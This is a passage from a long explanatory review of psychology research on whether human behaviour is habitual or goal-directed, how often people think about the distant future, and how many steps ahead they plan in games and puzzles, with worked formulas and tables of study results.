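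Unlike diaries, the gym data also show how people responded to a programme that encouraged them to attend more often. Gymgoers whose visits were more predictable responded less. This would make sense if the setting was prompting their visits and the rewards no longer mattered much. The result isn't conclusive, because someone who had carefully decided to exercise three times a week might also ignore the programme.

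A more basic problem with using predictability to measure habit is that a long-horizon optimiser in a stable setting would also be predictable, because the best act on one Monday would usually be the best act on the next. She would go to the gym at the same times and wash her hands at the same doors, and the program would classify her behaviour as habitual. To tell her apart from someone acting from habit, researchers have to change what the act leads to, for instance by making its reward worthless, and see whether the person stops.

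## Testing whether behaviour changes when its outcome changes

Making a reward worthless in this way is called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson developed the test with rats in the early 1980s. Psychologists have since tried it on people, using snacks, coins, loud noises and electric shocks.

### Rats, levers and nausea

Researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food. They then pair the food with lithium chloride, which makes the rat sick, so it comes to dislike the food. Finally, they return the rat to the lever and count how often it presses.

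The lever delivers no food during this last stage. If it did, the rat might press, taste the food and stop, which would only show that it had learned something new about the lever. With no food to taste, a rat has reason to press less only if it combines two things it learned separately: that pressing produces this food and that this food is now disgusting. *Investigating habits* describes how rats with moderate training pressed less. Rats with extensive training kept pressing, and Adams and Dickinson concluded that the lever and its surroundings were now prompting them to press directly, without regard to the food.

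The test relies on what people do rather than on how they describe it. Suppose Anna and Ben both buy coffee at the station every morning, and both say they do it without thinking. One evening they hear that the café has switched to a brand they can't stand. If Anna walks past the next morning and Ben buys a cup, only Ben's purchase counts as a habit, even though both would have given the same answers in a diary or text-message survey.

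But if Ben fails the test, he may have a strong habit, or he may have been too tired that morning to remember what he had heard. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) point out in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* that behaviour alone can't show whether a habit is strong or goal-directed control is weak.

### More practice rarely makes people less flexible

If people are like Adams's rats, practice should make them less sensitive to devaluation. For years, the only experiment to show this was by Tricomi and colleagues (2009), who tested 31 people. Participants pressed keys in a brain scanner to earn M&Ms and Fritos, and a different abstract picture signalled each snack. Sixteen people practised on one day and 15 on three days. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer found it pleasant, and went back to the keys. Those with one day of practice pressed less for the snack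 they were tired of, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

De Wit and colleagues then tried to produce habits through practice in five experiments with 304 people in total. The last two followed Tricomi's procedure closely but without the scanner.

| Experiment | People | What they worked for | Least and most practice | How it lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 74 | Avoiding a mild shock to the wrist | 2 and 33 trials per signal | Researchers disconnected one wrist |
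| 1B | 72 | Avoiding a loud noise | 4 and 96 trials per signal | Researchers removed one earpiece |
| 2 | 43 | Coins worth points | 32 and 160 trials per signal | Some coins now cost points |
| 3A | 64 | M&Ms and Fritos | About 1,900 and 8,600 key presses | People ate their fill of one snack |
| 3B | 51 | M&Ms and popcorn | About 2,100 and 11,400 key presses | People ate their fill of one snack |

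None of the five experiments showed that longer practice made people less sensitive to the change. In experiment 1A, participants' rate of responding fell by 74 percentage points for the disconnected wrist and by 2 points for the other. The closest result to an effect was in experiment 1B, where people with a medium amount of practice seemed slightly less sensitive than those with the least, but people with the most practice did not. Some participants kept working for worthless outcomes, especially in the two snack experiments, but they did so equally after short and long practice.

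Experiment 3B also tested whether an act that feels automatic is insensitive to its outcome. People with three days of practice agreed more strongly that they had pressed "without having to consciously remember to", although their answers to the other three questions about automaticity did not clearly differ. They still cut back on the devalued snack as much as everyone else. An act can therefore feel automatic and still depend on the value of its outcome, and this may be true of some of the 65% of daily acts that people said they started automatically.

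De Wit and colleagues don't conclude that people lack habits. Their training may have been too short, since everyday habits can take months to form. The noisy scanner in Tricomi's study may also have stressed people, which seems to make it harder to act on goals. Most of the human tasks involved two responses, whereas the classic rat experiments used a single lever. Rats that have a choice of responses during training also stay goal-directed, even after long practice.

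Later attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment make the scanner an unlikely explanation. Gera and colleagues (2023) used a scanner, and Pool and colleagues (2022) ran the experiment in several laboratories, but neither team found an effect of longer practice. When they sorted people by how much they had adjusted, most had barely adjusted, even after only one day of practice. Both teams suggested that the task created habits within a single day.

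Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer the simpler explanation that many of these people still wanted the food. Someone who has had enough M&Ms may still be happy to earn a bag to take home. The researchers therefore replaced snacks with money. They had 107 students press keys for pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each of which added to their pay, and then told them that one of the two would now reduce it. The amount of practice again made no difference to how much people cut back on the losing picture relative to the other. This time 66% of participants were in the group that clearly adjusted, with 77% after three days of practice and 56% after one. The researchers suspect that the extra practice helped people understand the task.

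They also reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies. In all three datasets, people who adjusted less also showed a smaller drop in liking for the devalued outcome, or a smaller gap in liking between the two outcomes. The correlations ranged from 0.20 to 0.32, so failed devaluation probably explains only part of the persistence. In their own experiment, the method of sorting people also wrongly labelled some participants as insensitive even though they never pressed for the devalued outcome. These participants had pressed so rarely before that they could not reduce their pressing by much.

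Another version of the test keeps the reward's value the same but breaks the link between the act and the reward. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports that this did not reveal habits after three days of training either. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* did reveal habits, using a phone game that people played in daily life rather than a laboratory task. Players with longer training were less sensitive to devaluation, but the most engaged players, who had practised more and earned more, were more likely to stay goal-directed.

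### Half a second to respond

People may form habits in these experiments and then overrule them. If overruling a habit takes time, rushing people should reveal the habit. Hardwick and three colleagues (2019) tested this by having 22 people learn which of four keys to press for each of four Phoenician letters. After the participants had practised for four days, at 1,000 trials a day, the researchers swapped the keys for two of the letters. When people could take their time, they learned the new keys in an average of 44 trials, about the same as the 40 they needed when they had hardly practised the old ones.

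The researchers then controlled how long people had to prepare. Participants heard four evenly spaced tones and had to press a key on the fourth. The letter appeared at some point in the 1.2 seconds before the fourth tone. With less than about 300 milliseconds to prepare, people guessed. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds they often pressed the old key, and with more time they usually pressed the new one. After minimal practice, the same people did not show this increase in old-key errors.

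Hardwick proposes that the letter triggers preparation of the old response, which the correct response soon replaces. Suppose the old response is ready after 350 milliseconds and the new one after 500. Someone who has to press a key at 400 milliseconds will press the old one, but at 700 milliseconds they will press the correct one. In the data, correct responses to the swapped letters lagged behind responses to the unchanged letters by about 155 milliseconds.

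People made some habitual errors without much time pressure. After four days of practice, they still pressed the old key by mistake more often than after minimal practice, even when they had 900 to 1,200 milliseconds to prepare. Another 14 people practised for 20 days and made more of these errors while learning the new keys at their own pace. They seem to have done this mainly because they were used to responding quickly and kept doing so.

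Swapping keys differs from devaluation because the person still wants the reward and only needs a different way to get it. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, compared the two changes. They trained two groups, of 29 and 28 people, for six days on the same game, in which a character called Sam contacted organisations to meet people or see landscapes. One group then learned that Sam had grown bored of either people or landscapes, so they should stop responding to the organisations that led to that reward. The other group learned that two organisations now required a different response.

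The researchers scored each group on an index where 0 means complete adjustment and 1 means none. When people had to respond differently, the index was 0.50 with 0.2 to 0.5 seconds of preparation and about 0.10 with more than 1.1 seconds. After devaluation, it fell only from 0.38 to about 0.32 with more preparation time. This may be partly because people could avoid errors after devaluation by doing nothing. Even under the greatest time pressure, they withheld their response on about 83% of the trials where they should have.

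Many of the remaining errors may have come from forgetting. Participants in the devaluation group knew 93% of the links between organisations and outcomes at the start but only 79% before the final test, and those who knew fewer tended to adjust their behaviour less. Someone who has forgotten that the yellow building leads to landscapes can't deliberately stop working for landscapes, however carefully she thinks. The study had no group with minimal training, so it can't show that practice caused the errors.

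### Two ways to calculate a choice

Researchers who model choice mathematically distinguish model-free control, which uses values stored from past reward, from model-based control, which predicts consequences. A model-free agent keeps a single number, Q, for each action and updates it after each reward, r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate, α, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far each new reward moves the stored value, Q. If Q is 0.5, α is 0.4 and the agent receives a reward of 1, Q rises to 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. The agent keeps no record of what the reward was or how the action led to it.

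A model-based agent works out the value of an action, a, when it needs to choose. It multiplies the value, V, of each possible outcome, s, by the probability that the action will lead to it, and adds up the results:

Q_MB(a) = Σ P(s | a) × V(s)

These formulas give a simple account of the rats' behaviour. Suppose that pressing the lever produces food 90% of the time and that food is worth 1. Both agents value the lever at about 0.9. Now the food makes them sick and is worth −1. The model-based agent recalculates and gets 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, so it stops pressing. The model-free agent hasn't pressed the lever since the food changed, so its stored value is still 0.9 and it keeps pressing. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the rat experiments similarly, with food worth 1 before devaluation and −1 afterwards.

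Real choices might combine the two methods, so researchers estimate a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

Q(a) = w × Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) × Q_MF(a)

A w of 1 means pure planning, and a w of 0 means pure reliance on stored values.

Researchers usually estimate w in people with the two-stage task of Daw and colleagues (2011). On each trial, a participant first chooses between two options, here called Left and Right. Left leads to a green screen 70% of the time and to a yellow screen 30% of the time, and Right does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, each with its own chance of reward. These chances drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

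Suppose every option currently has a value of 0.5 and α is 0.4. A participant chooses Left, which usually leads to the green screen but this time leads to the yellow one. They pick an option there and win 1 point. The best option on the yellow screen is now worth 0.7, while the best option on the green screen is still worth 0.5.

| First choice on the next trial | Model-free value | Model-based value | Mixture with w = 0.5 |
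|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.70 | 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Right | 0.50 | 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64 | 0.57 |

The model-free agent repeats Left because that choice has just won. The model-based agent switches to Right because Right is more likely to lead back to the yellow screen. With these numbers, the mixture favours switching only if w is above about 0.71. If the participant had reached the green screen and won there, both agents would have repeated Left. Trials with unlikely transitions are therefore the most informative. Daw and colleagues found signs of both methods in people's choices, and many researchers took the model-free part as a measure of habit.

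Feher da Silva and Hare challenged this in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). They found that participants who received more detailed instructions made mostly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. They also showed that a purely model-based agent can appear to mix model-based and model-free choice if it has misunderstood the task, and they found evidence that many participants had.

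For example, suppose the participant above wrongly believes that the unlikely transition means the routes have swapped, so that Left now usually leads to yellow. She values Left at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64 and Right at 0.56, so she repeats Left. If she had lost instead, the value of the option she picked would fall to 0.3. If the other yellow option were also worth 0.3, she would, with the same belief, value Left at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.36 and Right at 0.44, so she would switch. In both cases she is planning, but she makes the same choice as a model-free agent.

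Conversely, *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that small changes to the task can make a purely model-free agent produce the pattern that researchers usually attribute to planning. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* notes that the original task didn't reward planning much, so participants may also have had little reason to plan. A low estimate of w may therefore reflect confusion or a sensible decision to save effort.

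The model-free formula is also a doubtful description of habit. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on model-based choice adjusted better to devaluation, while the strength of model-free learning made no difference. In the phone game, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour. Some modellers now describe habit as a tendency to repeat what one has often done, whatever reward it brought.

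### Popcorn, exercise and the London Underground

Everyday habits have had years to form, so they may be harder to override than key presses practised for a few days. Neal and colleagues (2011) gave cinema-goers either fresh or stale popcorn. People with a weak habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more fresh popcorn than stale. Those with a strong habit ate the stale popcorn even though they said they disliked it. When the researchers repeated the test in a darkened meeting room with music videos, people with strong habits also ate less stale popcorn than fresh.

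Hunger and liking for popcorn did not explain the cinema results. But participants reported the strength of their own habits. The researchers also could not assign habits at random, so people who often eat popcorn at the cinema may differ from others in ways that nobody measured.

Moving to a new place can also reveal habits. Wood and colleagues describe a 2005 study of students who transferred to a new university. Those with strong exercise habits kept exercising regardless of their intentions if the setting was similar, such as an indoor track at both universities. If the setting changed, they continued only if they strongly intended to. Watching a student run on the same kind of track every week therefore wouldn't show whether she would continue without one. The students' television habits followed the same pattern.

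A strike on the London Underground in February 2014 allowed a test with far more people. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) used travel-card data to follow commuters who had to find another route while some stations were closed. About 5% of the affected commuters kept their new route after the strike. They could have tried it before, so they had apparently been commuting by a route they later judged worse.

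This is weaker evidence of habit than the popcorn experiment, because the commuters may not have known about the better route. The lasting changes were larger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that poor information was part of the problem. The 95% who did not switch permanently are also hard to interpret, because some were probably already using their best route and others may have gone back to a worse one out of habit. Still, someone optimising for the long term would have had good reason to try a few alternatives early on, since saving several minutes a day adds up over years of commuting.

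### Do goals drive habits too?

Wood and colleagues take results like these as evidence that habits form a system separate from goals, though the two interact. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020) argue instead that goals drive even habits.

The two views can lead to different predictions. A goal usually allows substitutes, so someone who wants comfort food might choose pizza, fried chicken or pie, whereas a habit is tied to one response in one setting. Changing the setting should therefore disrupt habits more than goals, and changing the reward should affect goals more than habits.

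Anderson and Wood's (2021) study of Facebook posts fits this prediction. Occasional users posted more after they received more likes and reactions, but frequent users did not. When Facebook changed its design in 2008, frequent users posted less and occasional users posted more. Wood and colleagues also cite evidence that Parkinson's disease can impair the learning of habits while leaving people able to learn the same tasks deliberately, and that amnesia can do the reverse.

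Kruglanski and Szumowska could reply that the researchers missed the relevant goal. Frequent posters may post to express themselves and care little about likes. De Houwer similarly suggests that regular cinema-goers value popcorn as part of the outing. Wood and colleagues answer that people who valued the stale popcorn should have reported liking it more, but they did not. However, people can dislike the taste of something and still want it as part of an occasion, as many do with wedding cake.

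The laboratory evidence is mixed. Vázquez-Millán's reanalysis supports the goal view for some snack experiments, since people who seemed to act out of habit often still wanted the food. Hardwick's results are harder to explain this way, because participants knew the new keys and could usually press them if given another few hundred milliseconds. Someone who thinks goals drive all action can still say that people under time pressure fall back on old knowledge about which act achieves their goal. It seems most likely that habits exist separately from goals, but that researchers have often mistaken goal-driven actions for habits.

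This dispute matters less to the question of long-term reasoning than one might expect, because the goals that could explain apparent habits in these experiments are short-term, such as earning a snack for later or enjoying an evening at the cinema. Even if every habit serves such a goal, people who act on habit aren't necessarily pursuing anything months or years away.

### Outcomes minutes away

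Passing the test does not show that a person reasons about long-term consequences. Participants in the snack experiments ate their winnings at the end of the session, and the two-stage task requires people to look only two steps ahead. Even someone who cares only about this afternoon would stop pressing a key that loses them money, as would someone who cares about their old age.

To test a distant aim in the same way, researchers would have to remove a benefit that is years away and leave every immediate reward in place. They would have to convince the man who runs to avoid his father's heart disease that running does nothing for his heart, while his friends still waited for him at the park. They would then have to watch him for weeks to see whether he kept running. None of the experiments above did anything like this.

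Failing the test is equally uninformative about distant aims. Hardwick's volunteers pressed the old key when they had about half a second to respond, but someone deciding whether to retrain as a nurse has months. She has time to overrule a habit, though she may use it to think about next year's rent rather than more distant aims.

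## Sampling how often people think about the future

Psychologists measure how often people think about the future by interrupting them during the day or asking them to record each such thought as it occurs. They have found that people think about the future often, but that more than half of those thoughts concern the same day or the coming week.

### How to catch a thought

In experience sampling, the prompts usually come at random moments, so the share of reports about the future approximates the share of time people spend thinking about it. In a thought diary, people make a note whenever they notice themselves thinking about the future. This gives a daily count but leaves out thoughts they don't notice. Both methods record only conscious thoughts.

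Researchers usually want to know whether a thought concerned the past, present or future, how far ahead it reached, and whether it was a plan or something else, such as a worry or a daydream. In most studies participants classify their own thoughts by ticking boxes, so the options offered affect the results.

### Text messages at random moments

*Everyday Thoughts in Time* (Baumeister, Hofmann and colleagues, 2020) reports two studies of this kind. In the larger one, the researchers texted 492 American adults, about half of them college students, six times a day for three days to ask about their most recent thought, and received 6,686 reports. They told participants that the future began five minutes from now, so wondering what to have for lunch in an hour counted. Participants could tick more than one time period, or none.

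| What the thought was about | Share of all thoughts |
|---|---|
| Present only | 40% |
| No particular time | 24% |
| Future only | 14% |
| Present and future | 12% |
| Past only | 4% |
| Other combinations | 5% |

In total, 30% of thoughts involved the future. In the smaller study, 34 people reported their thoughts for two weeks and had to choose only one of past, present or future for each thought. Of their 2,361 reports, 68% were about the present, 26% about the future and 6% about the past.

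In the larger study, people ticked "planning" for 74% of their future thoughts, which surprised the researchers. They suspect that much of this planning was simple, like reminding oneself to buy milk on the way home.

About 51% of future thoughts were about later the same day, 14% were about something more than a year away and 6% were about something more than ten years away. These figures overlap because people could tick several distances for one thought. Thoughts about something more than a year away made up about 4% of all thoughts if the 14% includes all of them, or about 6% if nobody who ticked "more than 10 years" also ticked "more than a year".

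Even the 4% may include thoughts that were mainly about today. A student thinking about this evening's revision and the career it might lead to could tick both "later today" and "more than a year". But the messages stopped at 9 p.m., so the figures also leave out thoughts people had during the night, such as worries about retirement.

### Fifty-nine lines in a notebook

In *Frequency, Characteristics and Functions of Future-oriented Thoughts in Daily Life*, D'Argembeau, Renaud and Van der Linden (2011) asked 16 young adults, nearly all of them students in Liège, to carry a notebook for a day and draw a line whenever they thought about their own future. They drew 59 lines on average, about one every 15 minutes, and individual totals ranged from 27 to 102. Participants felt the task had made them think about the future slightly more than usual.

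The same people then described ten future thoughts each, chosen freely over up to five days. Of these 160 thoughts, 31% concerned later the same day, 27.5% the next week, and only 12% anything more than a year away. Participants also chose one main purpose for each thought, and these purposes varied with how far in the future the thought was set.

| Main purpose of the thought | Up to a month ahead | More than a month ahead |
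|---|---|---|
| Planning an action | 63% | 21% |
| Making a decision or setting a goal | 14% | 28% |
| Reassurance or feeling better | 7% | 21% |
| Daydream with no obvious purpose | 7% | 23% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |

About half of the more distant thoughts served a plan, decision or goal, and most of the rest gave comfort or were daydreams. But people rated the distant thoughts as more important than the nearer ones, at 5.3 out of 7 compared with 4.3.

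The 12% may be too high, because people chose which thoughts to write down and may have favoured important ones. It also amounts to only about 19 thoughts. The link between how far ahead a thought reaches and its purpose is uncertain too, since Baumeister and colleagues found almost no correlation between that distance and whether the thought involved planning. Their participants could tick "planning" along with other options, so someone daydreaming about a house in the country could tick it after briefly wondering about the mortgage.

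### From 3% to 41%

In 1987, Klinger and Cox sampled people's thoughts with a beeper and found that only 12% dealt with the future. The larger text-message study found 30%, but only 14% of the thoughts in that study were purely about the future, which is close to Klinger and Cox's figure. Leaving out thoughts with no particular time raises the 30% to 39%, so the study's estimate can vary almost threefold depending on which thoughts are counted.

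*Conversational Time Travel* (Demiray, Mehl and Martin, 2018) collected other estimates and added one that didn't rely on people's own reports. Volunteers carried a recorder that captured snippets of sound through the day, and coders listened to what each person said. One group was 51 Americans whose partners had breast cancer, recorded for 50 seconds every nine minutes over a weekend. The others were 33 young and 48 older Swiss adults, recorded for 30 seconds at random times over four days.

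| What researchers measured | Share about the future |
|---|---|
| Recorded speech about one's own future | 3–7% |
| Thoughts at a beep (Klinger and Cox) | 12% |
| Thoughts at random prompts, in a later study | 13% |
| Thoughts at random prompts, choosing one period (Baumeister and colleagues) | 26% |
| Thoughts at random prompts, ticking any period (Baumeister and colleagues) | 30% |
| People's estimates of how they divide their thinking time | 38% |
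| Random prompts, counting only moments when the mind had wandered | 41% |

In all three groups, people talked about their own past two to three times as often as their own future. Demiray and colleagues suggest this is because sharing memories brings people closer, while people tend to make plans alone. Part of the difference comes from the coding, which counted the very near future as the present. Asking whether to stop at a supermarket on the way, for example, was coded as talk about the present. The recordings also can't show how far ahead people were thinking when they were silent.

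### How many thoughts a day reach beyond a year?

If people have 59 thoughts about the future a day and 12% of them reach beyond a year, they have about seven such thoughts a day:

59 × 0.12 ≈ 7

| Basis for the estimate | Future thoughts a day | Share beyond a year | Thoughts beyond a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notebook average | 59 | 12% | 7 |
| Participant with the fewest | 27 | 12% | 3 |
| Participant with the most | 102 | 12% | 12 |
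| Notebook average, with distances from the text-message study | 59 | 14–20% | 8–12 |
| Hourly rate from random phone calls | About 250 | 12% | 30 |

The last row uses a study by Gardner and Ascoli, who phoned people at random moments and asked how long their current thought had lasted. They estimated from the answers that adults under 50 have 16.6 thoughts about future tasks or events an hour, which comes to about 250 over 15 waking hours. Nobody has measured how many of those thoughts are about something more than a year away, so the 30 is only a rough guess.

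The text-message results also suggest that seven thoughts a day is too low. If 4% of thoughts are about something more than a year away, people spend about 36 minutes a day on such thoughts, and seven of them would have to average about five minutes each. People probably miss many thoughts when they have to notice and record them.

Not all of these seven thoughts involve reasoning about consequences. If half of them serve a plan, decision or goal, as in the Liège sample, that leaves three or four a day. But long-term consequentialist reasoning also includes thoughts about events only months away. Another 12.5% of the thoughts in the Liège sample were about events between a month and a year ahead, which adds about seven a day, before excluding those that don't serve a plan, decision or goal.

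### Errands and reminders

Kvavilashvili and Rummel (2020), in *On the Nature of Everyday Prospection*, reviewed the few studies on the content of people's future thoughts. They concluded that these thoughts are mostly about simple errands, obligations and plans for the same day or the next few days, and much less often about long-term goals or imaginary events.

In one of these studies, Plimpton and colleagues interrupted people 11 times during a dull 15-minute task. Among young adults without low mood, 60% of spontaneous thoughts about the future were about things they intended to do, such as buying a duvet cover, and 38% were about scheduled events, such as a job interview. Participants expected what they imagined to happen within a month for 71% of their future thoughts, and they had usually had the same thought before.

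Kvavilashvili and Rummel therefore suspect that many such thoughts are memories of plans people have already made. Remembering a plan takes less reasoning than making one. Such reminders often come during undemanding activities, when the mind is free to wander, as the students' minds often did during habitual acts. However, when Anderson and McDaniel sampled students' thoughts about things they needed to do, 46% of those thoughts involved forming a new intention and only 29% involved remembering an earlier one.

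Thinking about a planned task more often may help people to do it. Kvavilashvili and Fisher asked people to make a phone call at a set time a week later and to record each time the task came to mind. Young adults who thought about it more often were more likely to call on time, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.53. But those who cared more about the task may have both thought about it more and remembered it better.

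### Are people essentially forward-looking?

Seligman, Railton and colleagues (2013) argue in *Navigating Into the Future or Driven by the Past* that people and other animals choose actions by representing what might happen if they took them. They call this prospection and contrast it with the older view that past rewards and inner drives produce behaviour.

Much of the evidence Seligman and colleagues present comes from animals. Rats that had learned to turn left for food could no longer turn left after brain surgery, so they reached the food by turning 270 degrees to the right. A habit of making one particular movement can't explain that. In other experiments, animals learned to jump a barrier when a tone warned of a shock, and they kept jumping for hundreds of trials after the shocks had stopped. The researchers conclude that the animals expected jumping to prevent the shock. This is less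 convincing, because a strong habit might also have kept them jumping.

A low count of conscious thoughts about the future can't refute the thesis, because Seligman and colleagues describe prospection as "typically an implicit process" and allow habits to carry out parts of an action while a wider goal guides the whole. *Prospection by Any Other Name* (2013), a published response, agrees that prospection is important but denies that psychologists have neglected it, and argues that it is compatible with automatic behaviour.

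But the examples that support the thesis mostly involve very short time spans. A rat imagines the next turn in a maze, and a tone precedes a shock by five seconds. A goalkeeper who dives before the striker kicks the ball is predicting only the next half-second. Like the devaluation tests, these examples don't require anyone to think beyond the same day.

The sampled thoughts better fit a more modest theory. Baumeister, Vohs and Oettingen (2016) propose in *Pragmatic Prospection* that people think about the future to guide their actions, first imagining what they want and then working out how to get it. On this view, people should think mostly about the near future, because they will have to act in it soon.

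For the same reason, rarely thinking about the distant future is weak evidence against having long-term aims. Someone ten years into a research project still has to book a room for Tuesday. The distance codes record when an event will happen but not its purpose, so the nurse's reminder to bring her notes to tomorrow's dialysis session would count as a thought about tomorrow. Someone who did optimise for the long term might think about near and distant events about as often as everyone else does.

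### Rare thoughts and repeated thoughts

Random sampling can easily miss a rare thought that changes the rest of a person's life. If everyone spent ten minutes a year on a thought that led them to emigrate, marry or change career, a random prompt during waking hours would have about a 1 in 33,000 chance of catching it. The 6,686 text-message reports would therefore probably contain no such thought.

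Frequent thoughts about the future can also have no effect on behaviour. A man might daydream about moving to Portugal twice a day for twenty years without ever looking at a flat there. Some thoughts may even make the imagined outcome less likely. D'Argembeau and colleagues cite an experiment by Pham and Taylor on students preparing for an exam. Those who imagined getting a good grade studied least and did worst, while those who imagined studying spent the most time on it and got the best grades.

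## Measuring how many steps ahead people plan

Thought samples show how often people consider the future, but not how far they follow the consequences of an act before choosing it. Psychologists measure this as planning depth, the number of steps ahead a person works out. They mostly use games and puzzles, because the rules fix what each step can lead to.

### Ten billion sequences

Working out every possibility is rarely feasible. If each step offers b options, there are b^d different sequences of d steps. With ten options and ten steps, that makes:

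10^10 = 10,000,000,000

Considering all 10^10 sequences at one a second, without a break, would take about 317 years. A planner can shorten the work by looking fewer steps ahead or by considering fewer options at each step. Stopping after three steps leaves 10^3 = 1,000 sequences, and following only the two most promising options at each of the ten steps leaves 2^10 = 1,024.

### Inferring depth from choices

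If a move in a game wins a piece at once but leads to defeat three moves later, someone who looks one step ahead will take the piece, while someone who looks at least three steps ahead will leave it. One such choice proves little, because the player may have avoided the trap by luck. With many choices, researchers can write a program that searches for good moves, adjust it until its moves best match the person's, and use how far it searches as an estimate of how far ahead the person plans.

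Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues did this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), using a game where two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, trying to get four in a row. Their program gives each position a rough score by counting certain patterns of pieces. It then takes the most promising line of play found so far, adds possible next moves, scores the new positions and checks whether another line now looks better. It drops moves that score badly. It can make humanlike mistakes because it includes random noise and sometimes overlooks patterns.

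Planning depth is the number of moves in the best line the program has found when it stops searching. Both players' moves count, so a depth of six covers three of the player's own moves and three replies.

In the first experiment, 40 people played each other without a time limit. After the researchers fitted the program to each player, it correctly predicted 41% of the moves left out of the fitting, far more than chance. In a separate test with ten people, the squares the program searched tended to be the ones people looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54. This suggests that people were searching through possible moves.

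A planning depth of four to six moves best matched individual players. Depth grew with practice. Among 30 laboratory players, it rose by about a quarter of a move per session over five sessions, even though they played faster. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, it rose by just under one move over their first hundred games. The laboratory players' ratings improved by 90 points, of which the researchers attribute 36 to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns.

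The increase in planning depth with practice is more reliable than the estimated depth of four to six, which is higher than players' own impressions and some earlier estimates. The program stops searching at random times, so it often continues after its decision has stopped changing. When the researchers gave it a more sensible stopping rule, the estimated depth fell, but experienced players still planned further ahead. The program's later moves are also only loosely planned, so a depth of six doesn't mean a player has six definite moves in mind.

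### From one step to fourteen

People may plan fewer steps ahead in a game they have never played. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 302 people each played five unfamiliar board games once, along with tic-tac-toe. A program that looked one step ahead predicted their moves better than one that searched about five steps. It also best explained people's moves in 37 of the 41 games in the experiment.

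The deeper program also scored positions in a more sophisticated way, so part of its disadvantage may come from assuming knowledge that beginners lack. Late in a game, when there were fewer moves to consider, deeper searches fitted about as well as shallow ones. Experience can explain at most part of the difference between one step here and four to six in van Opheusden's game, because users of its mobile version had estimated depths well above one in their first twenty games. The two teams' programs also score positions differently, and a program with a better scoring method may need fewer steps to arrive at the same move.

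In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (2025), Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues varied how far ahead people had to plan to solve a puzzle. People had 60 seconds to trace a path on their phones through all the gems on a grid without visiting any point twice. They could solve some puzzles by always going to the nearest gem, but in others this led to a dead end, and they had to plan up to eight gems ahead. The researchers compared the path each person drew before first turning back with the paths of eight programs, which planned between one and eight gems ahead. For every group of puzzles, the program that matched people most often planned only as far ahead as those puzzles required.

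This analysis covers only the 65 of 160 recruits who attempted at least 80 of the 90 puzzles, so they were probably more persistent than most. The result also weakened when the researchers allowed for random errors. A program that always planned eight gems ahead then matched people about as well as one that adapted its depth to the puzzle.

Eluchans and colleagues also collect estimates for chess, which differ widely even among top players.

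| Task | What counts as a step | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar board games, first play | One move | 1 |
| Four-in-a-row | One move by either player | 4–6 |
| Gem puzzles | One gem | 1–8, depending on the puzzle |
| Chess, top players in older studies | One move | 3.6–5.4 on average |
| Chess, grandmasters in another study | One move | 13.8 on average |

### Cutting off branches and reusing old values

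Besides limiting how far ahead they look, people ignore some sequences of moves altogether. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) had 46 volunteers move between six boxes by pressing one of two keys. Each move won or lost points, and people had to plan between two and eight moves to get the highest total. Some moves brought a large loss but opened the way to a gain of 140. For one group the large loss was 140, and there was always an equally good route that avoided it. For the other two groups it was 100 or 70, so avoiding it could lower their total. For example, someone who refused to lose 70 points on the way to winning 140 gave up a net gain of 70.

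The researchers fitted a model in which people could stop evaluating a sequence at any point, with one probability after a large loss and another after any other move. For 40 of the 46 people, the estimated probability was higher after a large loss. Stopping after a large loss is called pruning, because the person cuts off a branch of possibilities without evaluating the moves that follow. People pruned about as much when it lowered their score as when it didn't. They also weighted losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains, but that didn't explain the pruning.

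Pruning had more effect in longer problems. People often accepted a loss of 70 to reach the larger gain when they had only three moves to plan, but tended to avoid the same moves when they came at the end of a five-move problem. If people prune in the same way outside the laboratory, someone who thinks of a degree and immediately pictures the debt may never consider the career it could lead to.

A planner can also look a few steps ahead and then use a value stored from past experience for everything after that. A chess player who sees that three moves lead to a kind of position she usually wins doesn't need to work out the rest of the game. Leaving out discounting, the value of an action, a, is then the sum of the rewards, r, over the next k steps plus the stored value, V, of the situation reached, s:

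Q(a) = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k + V(s_k)

If k is 0, this is model-free control, and if k reaches the end of the task, it is model-based control.

In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) tested this by adding a third stage to the two-stage task described earlier. People made two choices in a row to reach one of four final screens, only one of which held a reward. Each choice led to its usual destination 70% of the time.

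Suppose a participant's first choice takes her to its usual middle screen, but her second choice has an unusual result and leads to the reward. The rewarded final screen is easier to reach from the other middle screen, so someone who plans both steps will change her first choice next time. Someone who plans one step and then uses stored values will repeat her first choice, because she remembers that the middle screen led to the reward.

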